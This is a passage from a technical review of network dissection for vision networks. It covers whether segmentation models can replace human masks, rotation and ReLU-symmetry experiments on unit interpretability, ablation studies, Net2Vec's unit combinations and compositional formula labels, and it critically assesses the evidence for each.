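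La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that labels do not get noticeably worse when a model draws the masks. The IoU scores support this only in part, because each version is scored on its own masks. An IoU of 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks measures the overlap between the pixels where the unit fires and the pixels CAT-Seg marked, whether or not CAT-Seg marked them correctly. The higher score in the top range therefore doesn't show that the labels are better. A stricter test would score the labels found with CAT-Seg against the human masks.

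The same comparison on six more datasets, with 50 units each, gave these scores in the highest range:

| Probing dataset | Human masks | CAT-Seg masks |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, 847 classes | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Cityscapes | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Pascal-Context, 459 classes | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.051 |

Five of the pairs are close. The exception is Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object classes and whose human masks leave everything else unlabelled. CAT-Seg has to give every pixel one of the words on the list, so it probably marked walls and grass as the nearest of the 20 objects. Masks that are too large would also explain the other measures. With CAT-Seg's masks, the labels covered more of the firing pixels (36 per cent, compared with 25 with the human masks), but the units fired on less of the labelled area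 (6 per cent, compared with 11).

### When the masks change the label

In the highest activation range, which is closest to the one ordinary dissection uses, 44 per cent of the concepts differed between human and model masks. Many labels therefore differ even though the average scores are similar.

Some of the differences are harmless. One unit was labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's, but both labels probably refer to the same kind of device. Other differences are errors by the segmentation model, CAT-Seg, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. This mistake then appeared in the unit's label.

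La Rosa and Gilpin measured how closely the differing concepts were related. They first used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, to replace mismatched pairs with a shared parent term, unless that term was as vague as "furnishing". For the remaining pairs, they counted how often the two concepts appeared together in the images the label was based on.

| Relation between the two concepts | Share of all concepts |
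|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable shared term | 4% |
| Appear together in over 75% of the images | 8% |
| Appear together in over 50% of the images | 17% |
| Appear together less often or never | 19% |

These shares add up to 48 per cent, slightly more than the 44 per cent that differed, and the paper does not explain the gap.

The paper counts the first two rows as differences in granularity, meaning that the masks divide the scene at different levels of detail. That description fits "mountain" and "hill", but the group also includes "traffic light" and "road", which are different things that appear in the same photographs. Telling such pairs apart is the reason for using masks, so appearing together is weak evidence that a disagreement is harmless. Only the 4 per cent in the first row is clearly a matter of wording, although WordNet also misses some real matches, such as "cushion" and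 "pillow".

The human labels are not always correct either. In some cases, the images behind two different labels shared a visual pattern that had no word on the list, so both versions assigned the label of a similar concept. The disagreement then shows that neither label is very good.

Repeating the dissection with a second segmentation model can show how much a label depends on the masks. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five open-vocabulary models on the scene network, and the average IoU in the highest range varied from 0.064 to 0.082. OpenSeeD scored lowest, close to the 0.065 of the fixed-vocabulary model, with which it shares training data and part of its architecture. The similarity suggests that the score partly reflects the segmentation model, so a second model with different training provides a better check.

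### The user study

The user study of the bird classifier's labels also covered the scene network. Its 100 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and had experience with AI evaluation tasks. La Rosa and Gilpin excluded three who finished in under 10 minutes, as the median time was about 30 minutes. Besides fit and relevance, participants rated precision, or how many concepts in a label had the right level of detail, again from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

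| Network and masks | Fit | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human masks | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human masks on ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The large difference in relevance on the bird network arose mainly because the human masks marked rooms and streets, and it has little to do with who drew the masks. The result is still a good argument for model masks, because they made it possible to use suitable images and words.

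The scene network gives a fairer test of the masks, since both versions used the same images and words. The ratings for human and open-vocabulary masks did not differ significantly. But the study had only 60 questions per network, split evenly between three methods and three ratings, and every question showed a different unit. Each average in the table therefore covers only about seven units, and the three methods were never compared on the same unit. With so few units, a gap of 0.2 could easily come from the choice of units, although the gap of 2.8 in relevance on the bird network could not.

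The precision ratings are also hard to interpret. On the bird network, the fixed-vocabulary labels scored almost as high as the open-vocabulary ones, although they were mostly "bird" when the highlighted regions showed heads or wings. Participants rarely penalised a word that was true but too general. They rated each label separately, and many never saw a more specific alternative.

### Errors that the segmentation model adds

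When a model draws the masks, a high IoU means only that two networks respond to the same places, not that a unit fires where a person saw the concept, as it would with human masks. If both networks respond to vertical tanks and the segmentation model labels them as arcade machines, the unit gets a high IoU for the wrong concept. La Rosa and Gilpin note that such mistakes are easy to spot by looking at the images, but that requires inspecting the units one by one, which dissection was supposed to avoid.

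Many of the errors come from the word list. The model gives anything that has no word on the list the nearest available one, as probably happened with Pascal VOC. Adding "background" and "other" gives the model labels for these pixels, but how well this works depends on its training. Adding any word can also change the masks of existing words, because the words compete for the same pixels. A user who adds "shop window" to improve one unit's label has to regenerate every mask made with that list, and other units' labels may change.

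A higher IoU after such a correction is weaker evidence than it seems, because picking the best label from a longer list tends to raise the top score even if the new words are no better than the old ones. Testing the corrected label on images not used to choose the words would be more convincing.

Overlapping lists also make it harder to find the best label. The bird experiment used separate lists for species, colours, parts and coloured parts, so one pixel could count as both "blue bird" and "bird's wing". The usual search for labels keeps only a few promising candidates at each step. In their work on optimal explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin found that this search misses the best label in 10 to 40 per cent of cases when concepts overlap. The bird experiment used a version of the same search.

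Patterns remain difficult for open-vocabulary models, whatever the list contains. Many of these models were trained on text in a fixed form, such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an object, which suits "tree" but not "striped" or "chequered". When La Rosa and Gilpin tried wordings better suited to explaining units, both the masks and the labels got worse, because the models had not been trained on those wordings. Broden's texture images have problems too, but people chose their labels.

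### Newer segmentation models

SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta, removes the forced choice between words. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes how SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time and returns a mask and a score for whether the concept is present in the image. Given a picture of tanks and the phrase "arcade machine", it can return nothing. Since each phrase gets its own mask, the same pixels can be labelled both "cat" and "animal".

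The user has to choose a minimum confidence score for masks, which adds another threshold to the procedure. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) discards masks that score below 0.20. It also shows that SAM 3 is sensitive to wording. A bare class name such as "aeroplane" works, but adding "a photo of a" before it produced no masks on any test image. In a dissection, a prompt worded that way would make a concept seem to be missing from the whole dataset.

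SAM 3 is of little use for concepts that are not objects. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tried several phrases on one image, and the model returned masks only for "sofa" and "mirror". They trained an extension that also handles phrases such as "transparent object" and "shadow", but its mask for "shadow" also covered a dark sofa. With such a mask, network dissection could label a unit that responds to dark furniture as "shadow".

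Masks drawn by models can also have the wrong level of detail. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) reports that masks from SAM 2.1, an earlier version, follow the edges of objects closely but sometimes merge different things or split one object into several pieces. Sharp edges are of limited use in dissection, and a mask that covers a whole door when the word is "handle" would do much more harm than a slightly inaccurate edge.

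Human masks remain the standard for compositional explanations. In their slides for a 2026 machine learning conference, La Rosa and Gilpin still define the method by overlap with human annotations. Users can also check a model's masks against a small number of human ones. Rough outlines for 100 images would take one person about 12 hours at the Cityscapes rate. Users could then measure how well the model marks each concept and distrust the labels that rely on concepts it marks badly.

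## Whether a single unit is the right thing to label

Better masks and longer word lists can improve a label, but the label still describes a single unit. The same scoring works on weighted sums of a layer's units, so labelling individual units makes sense only if they match concepts better than arbitrary sums do.

### Directions, bases and rotations

A hypothetical layer has two units, one that fires on lamps and one that fires on grass. At each location the layer outputs a pair of numbers, $(a_1, a_2)$, which is a point in a plane. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in that plane. The activation along a direction is the sum of the two numbers, weighted by the arrow's coordinates. Each unit is a direction, and the lamp unit is the arrow $(1, 0)$.

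A basis is a set of directions that is just large enough to recover the original numbers. The two units form one basis, and turning both arrows by 45 degrees gives another:

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

The layer outputs $(10, 0)$ where the picture shows a lamp, and the rotation changes this to $(7.1, -7.1)$. It outputs $(0, 10)$ where the picture shows grass, which becomes $(7.1, 7.1)$. The first new direction fires equally on lamps and grass, so neither word describes it well, while the second still fires only on grass. The rotation loses no information, because we can recover the original outputs using $a_1 = (r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $a_2 = (r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt 2$.

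With 256 units, a random rotation mixes the activations far more thoroughly. Each new direction is a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights of about 1/16 in size. Roughly half the weights are positive, so any of about 128 units can raise the activation along that direction.

### The rotation experiment

Zhou and colleagues consider two explanations for units that match concepts. One is that most directions in a layer's space match some concept, and units do so only because each unit is also a direction. The other is that such matches are unusual, and training has lined the units up with concepts. The first was the default view at the time. Earlier researchers had compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random mixtures of units, and had found no difference in how meaningful the two sets of images were.

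The case for the second explanation, which Bau and colleagues first made in 2017, has three steps:

1. Rotating a layer preserves all its information. If the layer outputs $f(x)$ and $g$ is the rest of the network, one can rotate the output to $r = Qf(x)$ and rotate it back inside the next step. The network $g(Q^T r)$ then makes exactly the same predictions.
2. If most directions matched a concept, the rotated layer would have about as many unique detectors as the original, though perhaps for different concepts.
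3. The rotated layer has 80 per cent fewer.

Individual units therefore match concepts more often than randomly rotated directions do, but the network's accuracy does not depend on this. The 80 per cent drop in detectors comes from the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, after a rotation drawn at random from all possible rotations of the layer's 256-dimensional space. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. The team also ran ten full rotations each on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

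In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of a Places365 AlexNet, whose accuracy was 50.3 per cent, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent without a rotation and 51.7 per cent with one. The similar results are expected, since the first retrained layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and can absorb a rotation into its weights.

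### How much the 80 per cent shows

The experiment contradicts the earlier finding, but one of Zhou and colleagues' examples suggests how both results could arise. After the rotation, the best "head" detector's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Someone who judged only the top images could easily have rated the two as equally good.

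The size of the drop also depends on the detector cut-off, which is usually an IoU of 0.04. Suppose a layer detects ten concepts, eight with an IoU of 0.045 and two with an IoU of 0.1. If a rotation lowered every score by 20 per cent, the eight would fall to 0.036, below the cut-off, while the two would fall to 0.08 and still count. The number of unique detectors would therefore drop by 80 per cent. Comparing the average IoU before and after the rotation would better measure how much the matches weaken.

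Broden's vocabulary also favours single units over rotated directions. In the two-unit example, "lamp OR grass" would describe the first rotated direction perfectly, but ordinary dissection can assign it only one of the two words. This matters less for a real layer, because no short label could cover a mixture of 128 units.

A more serious problem is that random directions are a weak baseline. If a layer's concepts lay along 256 other directions, each 30 degrees away from one unit, the units would match those concepts fairly well, while a random direction in such a large space would be nearly at right angles to almost all of them. The units would then score much higher than random directions without being the best directions to label. The partial rotations do not rule this out, because they too turn the layer towards a random basis.

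Some networks do seem to have directions that are better to label than single units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that dimensionality reduction often finds directions that encode single features, even though many individual units respond to several unrelated things. Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders are two ways to search for such directions. A rotation experiment that compared units with directions found by one of these methods would be a harder test.

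A unit can match a concept better than a random mixture of units does and still respond to more than one concept. A unit that fires on lamps half the time and on sofas the other half is far more selective than a sum over 256 units, and it could easily pass the cut-off for "lamp".

### Why ReLU favours the unit basis

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer a reason why units might be special. It lies in the activation function, the step that a network applies to each unit's number separately. They ask which transformations $A$ a network could apply before that step and still undo afterwards. Formally, for an activation function $\sigma$, there must be a matrix $B$ with

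$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the only such transformations are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. The next layer could compensate for swapping the lamp and grass units or doubling one of them, but not for rotating them by 45 degrees. The rotation would turn a lamp's activations into $(7.1, -7.1)$, which ReLU changes to $(7.1, 0)$. A location that activates both units at half strength, $(5, 5)$, would also become $(7.1, 0)$, so the next layer would receive the same input for both.

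Godfrey and colleagues prove that the permitted transformations map unit directions only to unit directions. Any finite set of directions that these transformations map to itself contains only unit directions and their opposites. If a layer has no activation function, however, the next layer can undo any invertible transformation, so the architecture favors no basis.

They tested the first part on a small five-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images with about 87 per cent accuracy. They transformed the values that enter a ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering and rescaling did. This result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' control, because their rotation came after the ReLU, where a layer of weighted sums could undo it.

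If the second part is right, rotating a layer without an activation function should not reduce the number of interpretable units, which dissection can check. Godfrey and colleagues compared three networks trained on ImageNet, all built from blocks that add their result to their input. They dissected the output of such a block.

| Network | Activation function on the block's output | Interpretable units as the rotation increases |
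|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | none | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The modified ResNet-50 gives the cleanest comparison, since ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in other ways too. Both networks without a final activation function started with far fewer interpretable units, so their counts had less room to fall. That cannot explain why the count rose in ConvNeXt, where the original units were worse to label than random mixtures of them. The count also rose with rotation in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50.

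The theory describes what the architecture permits. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effects of training, including common techniques that break these symmetries, and they present it as a possible justification for studying units. It also holds only for some layers. The 80 per cent drop in AlexNet does not show what will happen in a layer without an activation function, so anyone dissecting such a layer should first rotate it and count the detectors again.

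If units were the natural carriers of meaning, one might also expect two separately trained networks to learn the same units in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, using 32 pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks that were about 91 per cent accurate. The joined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals when the connecting layer could use any weighted sums of the units, but they lost up to about 10 percentage points at most layers when it could only reorder and rescale the units. The units of two networks therefore correspond to a considerable extent, but some of what a single unit carries in one network must be spread over several in the other.

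### Batch normalisation

Training methods can also weaken the alignment between units and concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that adjusts each unit's values to a standard average and spread during training. This network was about as accurate as the ordinary version (50.5 and 50.0 per cent) but had markedly fewer detectors. Three ordinary networks with different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

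The authors attribute this to batch normalisation "whitening" the activations. Putting the units on a common scale lets the network rotate its internal axes more easily during training, which may have an effect similar to a random rotation. They call this an intuition and did not test it. However, batch normalisation adjusts each unit separately, without mixing them, and the ReLU that follows still favours the unit basis if Godfrey and colleagues are right.

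The effect of batch normalisation can also be described without rotation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalisation. In the networks trained with it, fewer units responded mainly to one class, and the average unit carried more information about the classes as a whole. A unit that helps with many classes may respond to several different things, and possibly none of them overlaps enough with the unit's activation mask to pass the cut-off.

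Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, has a similar effect when applied to the dissected layer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off half of the units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer at each training step. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, and the number of interpretable units fell greatly. Dropout favors spreading information over many units, because any one of them may be switched off.

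Neither technique prevents units from being readable. ResNet uses batch normalisation and still has the most unique detectors in Zhou and colleagues' ranking, though its wide layers contribute to that count. However, a network with few detectors may have spread its concepts over more units rather than learned fewer concepts.

### Removing units from a network

A label describes what a unit responds to, which may differ from what the network uses it for. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues found an "airplane" unit with an IoU of 0.09 in a VGG-16 scene classifier. Its peak activation alone separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent (guessing would give 50). But a network could contain such a unit without using it. Freiesleben therefore says that a unit represents a concept only if it fires on the concept and removing or altering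 the unit changes how the network uses the concept.

Researchers test the second condition by ablation. They set a unit's output to zero everywhere, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much accuracy drops.

Morcos and colleagues asked whether ablating selective units does more damage. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

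where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. The measure is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage from ablating it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Networks that relied more on single units also generalised worse. Out of 200 CIFAR-10 networks, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. In another digit classifier, described in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a unit that responded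 almost exclusively to one class was no more important to overall accuracy than other units.

These results are weaker evidence against network dissection than they seem, because they concern selectivity for classes, and a concept is usually not a class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, six of them animals. A perfect eye detector that was equally active for all six and inactive for the other four would have a class selectivity of only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues say their results may extend to units selective for features, but they did not examine this.

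Ablating one unit at a time in a trained network also has limits, since other units may do the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that earlier studies often relied on such ablations, or on techniques like batch normalisation that change selectivity only indirectly. Leavitt and Morcos, whose work Freiesleben summarises, controlled selectivity during training by adding a term that rewarded or penalised it. Penalising class selectivity sometimes improved performance, and rewarding it worsened performance. Networks can therefore do well without units that specialise in one class, but an existing network may still use the ones it has.

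### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues argued that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit in a Places365 AlexNet whose top images showed beds. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

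The last figure uses the worst-affected of 365 classes for each unit, so even a general disturbance would look somewhat specific to one class. To check this, the researchers rotated the layer and removed random directions instead of units. The damage was less concentrated in particular classes. This supports the rotation experiment with a measure that does not involve Broden or the detector cut-off, although the comparison is again with a random basis.

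Freiesleben finds these effects unimpressive. He puts the average loss for a class at about 8 per cent and infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's "airplane" units would probably make little difference to its recognition of airplanes. But the losses accumulate when the removed units serve the same class. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Nobody in these studies removed the 37 airplane units, so his prediction is untested.

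The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues gives the clearest figures. They ranked the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one worsened the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then tested groups of units on new images. The ski-resort column gives the accuracy of deciding whether an image shows a ski resort, with ski-resort and other images weighted equally as groups.

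| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Level of guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The network thus needs little more than these 20 units to recognise a ski resort, and it can hardly do so without them. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on this two-way test, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

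### From effect to label, and from label to effect

The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues conclude that the network recognizes a scene by recognizing the objects in it. The labels fit, but the team chose the units by their effect and read the labels afterwards. "Sky", "person" or "fence" would have seemed just as sensible. A stricter test would show people the four labels for each class in random order and ask them to identify the class.

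Users of network dissection want to predict a unit's effect from its label. Zhou, Sun and colleagues came closest to testing this in a classifier. They trained five copies of AlexNet and recorded which class was most impaired by the removal of each unit. They then trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies to predict that class from a unit's IoU scores, and tested it on the units of the other two. It was right for 38.67 per cent of the units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes, so the scores contain information about function.

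Two measures based directly on the classes did about as well, at 38.28 and 38.08 per cent. Two layers of 256 units make 512 test cases, so the three results differ by only one to three units. The prediction was wrong for more than 60 per cent of the units, even though it used each unit's scores for all 1,198 concepts, whereas a dissection report gives a single word.

A label can fail to predict which classes depend on a unit, even when the connection is clear in hindsight. One unit in an ImageNet network responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle" most. All three often carry lettering, but few people would have predicted those classes from the words "trade sign".

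A high IoU is also a weak guide to importance. Removing units that matched a concept more closely tended to do more damage to the most affected class, but the relation was weaker than for class selectivity. Bau and colleagues found that units among the four most important for many classes had higher IoU scores than units important to one class or none. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights, which does not measure how well it matches a concept, also predicted both kinds of damage. To show that a good match with a concept matters in itself, one would have to compare units with weights of similar size.

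The strongest evidence that a unit's label predicts its effect comes from image generators. Bau and colleagues dissected a network that generates pictures of churches, comparing its units with the objects in the pictures. They then chose units by label, removing the 20 with the highest IoU for "tree". Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. Forcing 20 "door" units to be active added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

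Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. The result may not carry over to classifiers. A generator's units help to draw the object they are labeled with, so the label and the effect concern the same thing. In a classifier, a unit's label describes something in the input, while its effect is on which class the network chooses.

Labels and ablations also cover different parts of a unit's behaviour. In the 2020 paper, the label depends on the highest 1 per cent of a unit's activations, or about two of the 196 locations in an average image, while ablation removes the activations at all 196. La Rosa and colleagues found that weaker activations affect a network's predictions about as much as the strongest ones. The bed unit's effect on "bedroom" could therefore come partly from responses that its label does not describe. Setting only the activations above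 the cut value to zero and measuring the effect on each class would show how much comes from the activations that the label is based on.

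## Concepts spread over units, and units with several concepts

Network dissection labels each unit with at most one concept. When many units carry a concept jointly, so that none of them matches it well, the method tends to give them no label. When a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts, its label tends to be misleading.

### Two invented layers

Take a dataset of 1,000,000 pixels. At τ = 0.005, each unit fires on 5,000 of them. Dogs also cover 5,000 pixels. In the first layer, 40 units share the work of detecting dogs. Exactly three of them fire at every dog pixel, and never more than two fire anywhere else. If they share the work equally, each unit fires on 375 dog pixels, and its IoU with "dog" is

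$$\frac{375}{5{,}000 + 5{,}000 - 375} = 0.039$$

Each of the 40 units has an IoU with "dog" just below the detector cut-off, so none counts as a dog detector, and a unit that matches no other concept gets no label. Yet the rule "at least three of these units fire" marks exactly the dog pixels, so its IoU is 1.

A polysemantic unit in the second layer fires on 5,000 pixels. Half of them lie on lamps, which cover 10,000 pixels, and half lie on horses, which cover 12,000.

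$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{lamp}} = \frac{2{,}500}{12{,}500} = 0.20 \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{horse}} = \frac{2{,}500}{14{,}500} = 0.17$$

Dissection labels the unit "lamp", with a score as high as those of many published examples. The label is "lamp" rather than "horse" only because lamps cover less of the dataset. A user who kept every concept above the cut-off would see both, but also many lower-scoring concepts that don't indicate a separate response, such as "yellow" for a unit that responds to yellow lamps.

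### Learning how to combine units

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) begins by arguing that a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene, so combinations of units must encode at least some concepts. The argument does not establish how many concepts are encoded this way. A network trained to name objects may not need all of Broden's 1,197 concepts, and some concepts could still have a unit to themselves.

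To measure this, they learned a separate set of weights for each concept. The main experiments used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit $k$, they applied the usual cut value $T_k$ to get a mask of firing locations, and then predicted the concept mask from a weighted sum of these masks:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket equals 1 where the unit fires and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the prediction marks a location if that value is above one half, meaning the sum is positive. A negative weight can therefore correct another unit's error. If a dog unit also fires on sofas, a sofa unit with a large negative weight can cancel those responses.

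Training adjusted the weights to reduce the error at each pixel, correcting for the concept's size. A second version, for classification, predicted only whether an image contained the concept, using each unit's average activation over the image. Fong and Vedaldi ran the segmentation test on the 682 concepts with pixel masks and the classification test on 1,189 concepts.

They compared the result with the best single unit, which they chose on training images, and scored both on validation images. This is fairer than ordinary dissection, which picks the best match and reports its score on the same images. However, they calculated IoU only on images that contain the concept, as in the chest X-ray study, so the scores are not comparable with Bau and colleagues'.

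### How much the combination gains

The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single unit is a special case of a weighted sum, with one weight above zero and the rest at zero, so a combination should almost never score lower than a single unit. The size of the gain matters more. In networks trained with labels, combinations scored about two to four times as high as single units. In networks trained without labels, on tasks such as tracking objects or predicting sounds, they scored five to six times as high. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that networks trained without labels encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way.

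The combination lost mostly on concepts that were hard to train. Some had only 10 to 100 training images, and others covered less than 1 per cent of an image on average. Of 133 failures in the fifth layer's classification test, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training examples. These cases don't show that a single unit encodes the concept completely.

To find out how many units a concept needs, the researchers kept only the units with the largest weights and trained again. The number of units at which performance stopped improving varied by category and task. For segmentation in the fifth layer, it was 8 for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, scenes needed about 15 units, and most categories needed no more than 50.

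These numbers are rough. With more than 8 units, the segmentation scores for materials and parts went down, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Choosing units by their weight in the full combination may also miss a smaller set that works just as well. The segmentation formula also has no constant term, so it cannot express a rule like "at least three units fire". It would detect the dogs in the invented layer only imperfectly, and real layers may also contain information that it misses.

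If a weighted combination of units detects a concept, the layer contains information about that concept, but this does not show that the network uses it. The weights learned for "airplane" could give weight to a sky unit because airplanes and sky appear together, even if the network represents the two separately.

### What single-unit scores still tell

A unit's IoU with a concept was significantly correlated with its positive weight in the combination for 82 per cent of the concepts in the fifth layer and 47 per cent in the first. Dissection scores therefore contain information even below the cut-off of 0.04. Someone who suspects that a layer encodes dogs across several units can start with the units that have the highest "dog" scores, even if none reaches the cut-off.

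Fong and Vedaldi also measured IoU on individual images. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had an IoU of 0 in many images that contained the concept, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. The dataset-wide IoU does not show how often this happens. The learned combinations of units produced useful masks even on the dog and airplane images where they did relatively badly.

The weights can also be compared between concepts. In the fifth layer, the segmentation weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73), while the classification weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "muzzle" and "paw". A list of one-word labels doesn't include these relations. The difference between the two tasks also shows that the weights depend on what they were trained to do, so there isn't one correct combination of units for each concept.

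The same experiments provide early evidence on the other problem, units that serve several concepts. One unit in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, though it may not be polysemantic, since one description covers everything it responds to. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of the units were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the segmentation test. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because every concept has a best unit, however poor the match. With more than ten concepts for every first-layer unit, many units were bound to be chosen repeatedly.

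### Labels made of several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still label single units, but let a label combine concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. The invented unit could then be labelled "lamp OR horse". They threshold activations and score labels by IoU in the same way as network dissection.

Trying every formula is impractical. With the 1,105 concepts in their experiment, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three different concepts, though many of them mean the same thing. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which works as follows:

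1. Score every single concept, as in ordinary dissection, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each of the connecting words, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

The user has to set that length beforehand, as Kopf and colleagues point out, and the method still needs concept masks.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels units with logical formulas that combine several concepts. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Network dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts while excluding football fields. The unit evidently responds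 to sports grounds in general, and the formula makes up for the lack of a single label for them.

### Why longer formulas score higher

A higher IoU does not always mean that the formula describes the unit better. Let $I$ be the number of pixels in both masks, $N$ the number of firing pixels, and $E$ the number of labelled pixels where the unit does not fire, so that the IoU is $I/(N+E)$. Adding a concept with OR brings in $i$ new shared pixels and $e$ new pixels where the unit does not fire. The score improves if

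$$\frac{I + i}{N + E + e} > \frac{I}{N + E}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{i}{e} > \mathrm{IoU}$$

The lower the current score, the easier it is to improve. At an IoU of 0.059, a concept helps if a little under 6 per cent of the pixels it adds are firing pixels. That is about eleven times the rate for random pixels, but the search picks from more than a thousand concepts, some with very few images. A few will pass because of a handful of photographs. AND NOT removes pixels, and helps if it removes few firing pixels compared with non-firing ones. Adding "AND NOT railing" may improve the score by removing non-firing pixels in a few images.

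Raising the limit on formula length cannot lower the best score, provided shorter formulas are still allowed. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit, the maximum IoU would approach 1. A formula that long would amount to a list of what happens to be in the images where the unit fires.

La Rosa and colleagues compared single concepts with formulas of three and found that the other measures did not improve in the same way.

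| Measure | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Firing pixels that the label covers | 14% | 15% |
| Labelled pixels where the unit fires | 15% | 18% |
| Similarity of activations with the rest of the image hidden | 0.62 | 0.57 |

IoU rose by more than half, while the labels covered hardly any more of the units' behaviour. La Rosa and colleagues describe the gain in IoU as a degenerate effect of length. For the last row, they hid everything outside the labelled region and compared the unit's activations with those for the full image. The longer labels did slightly worse on this test.

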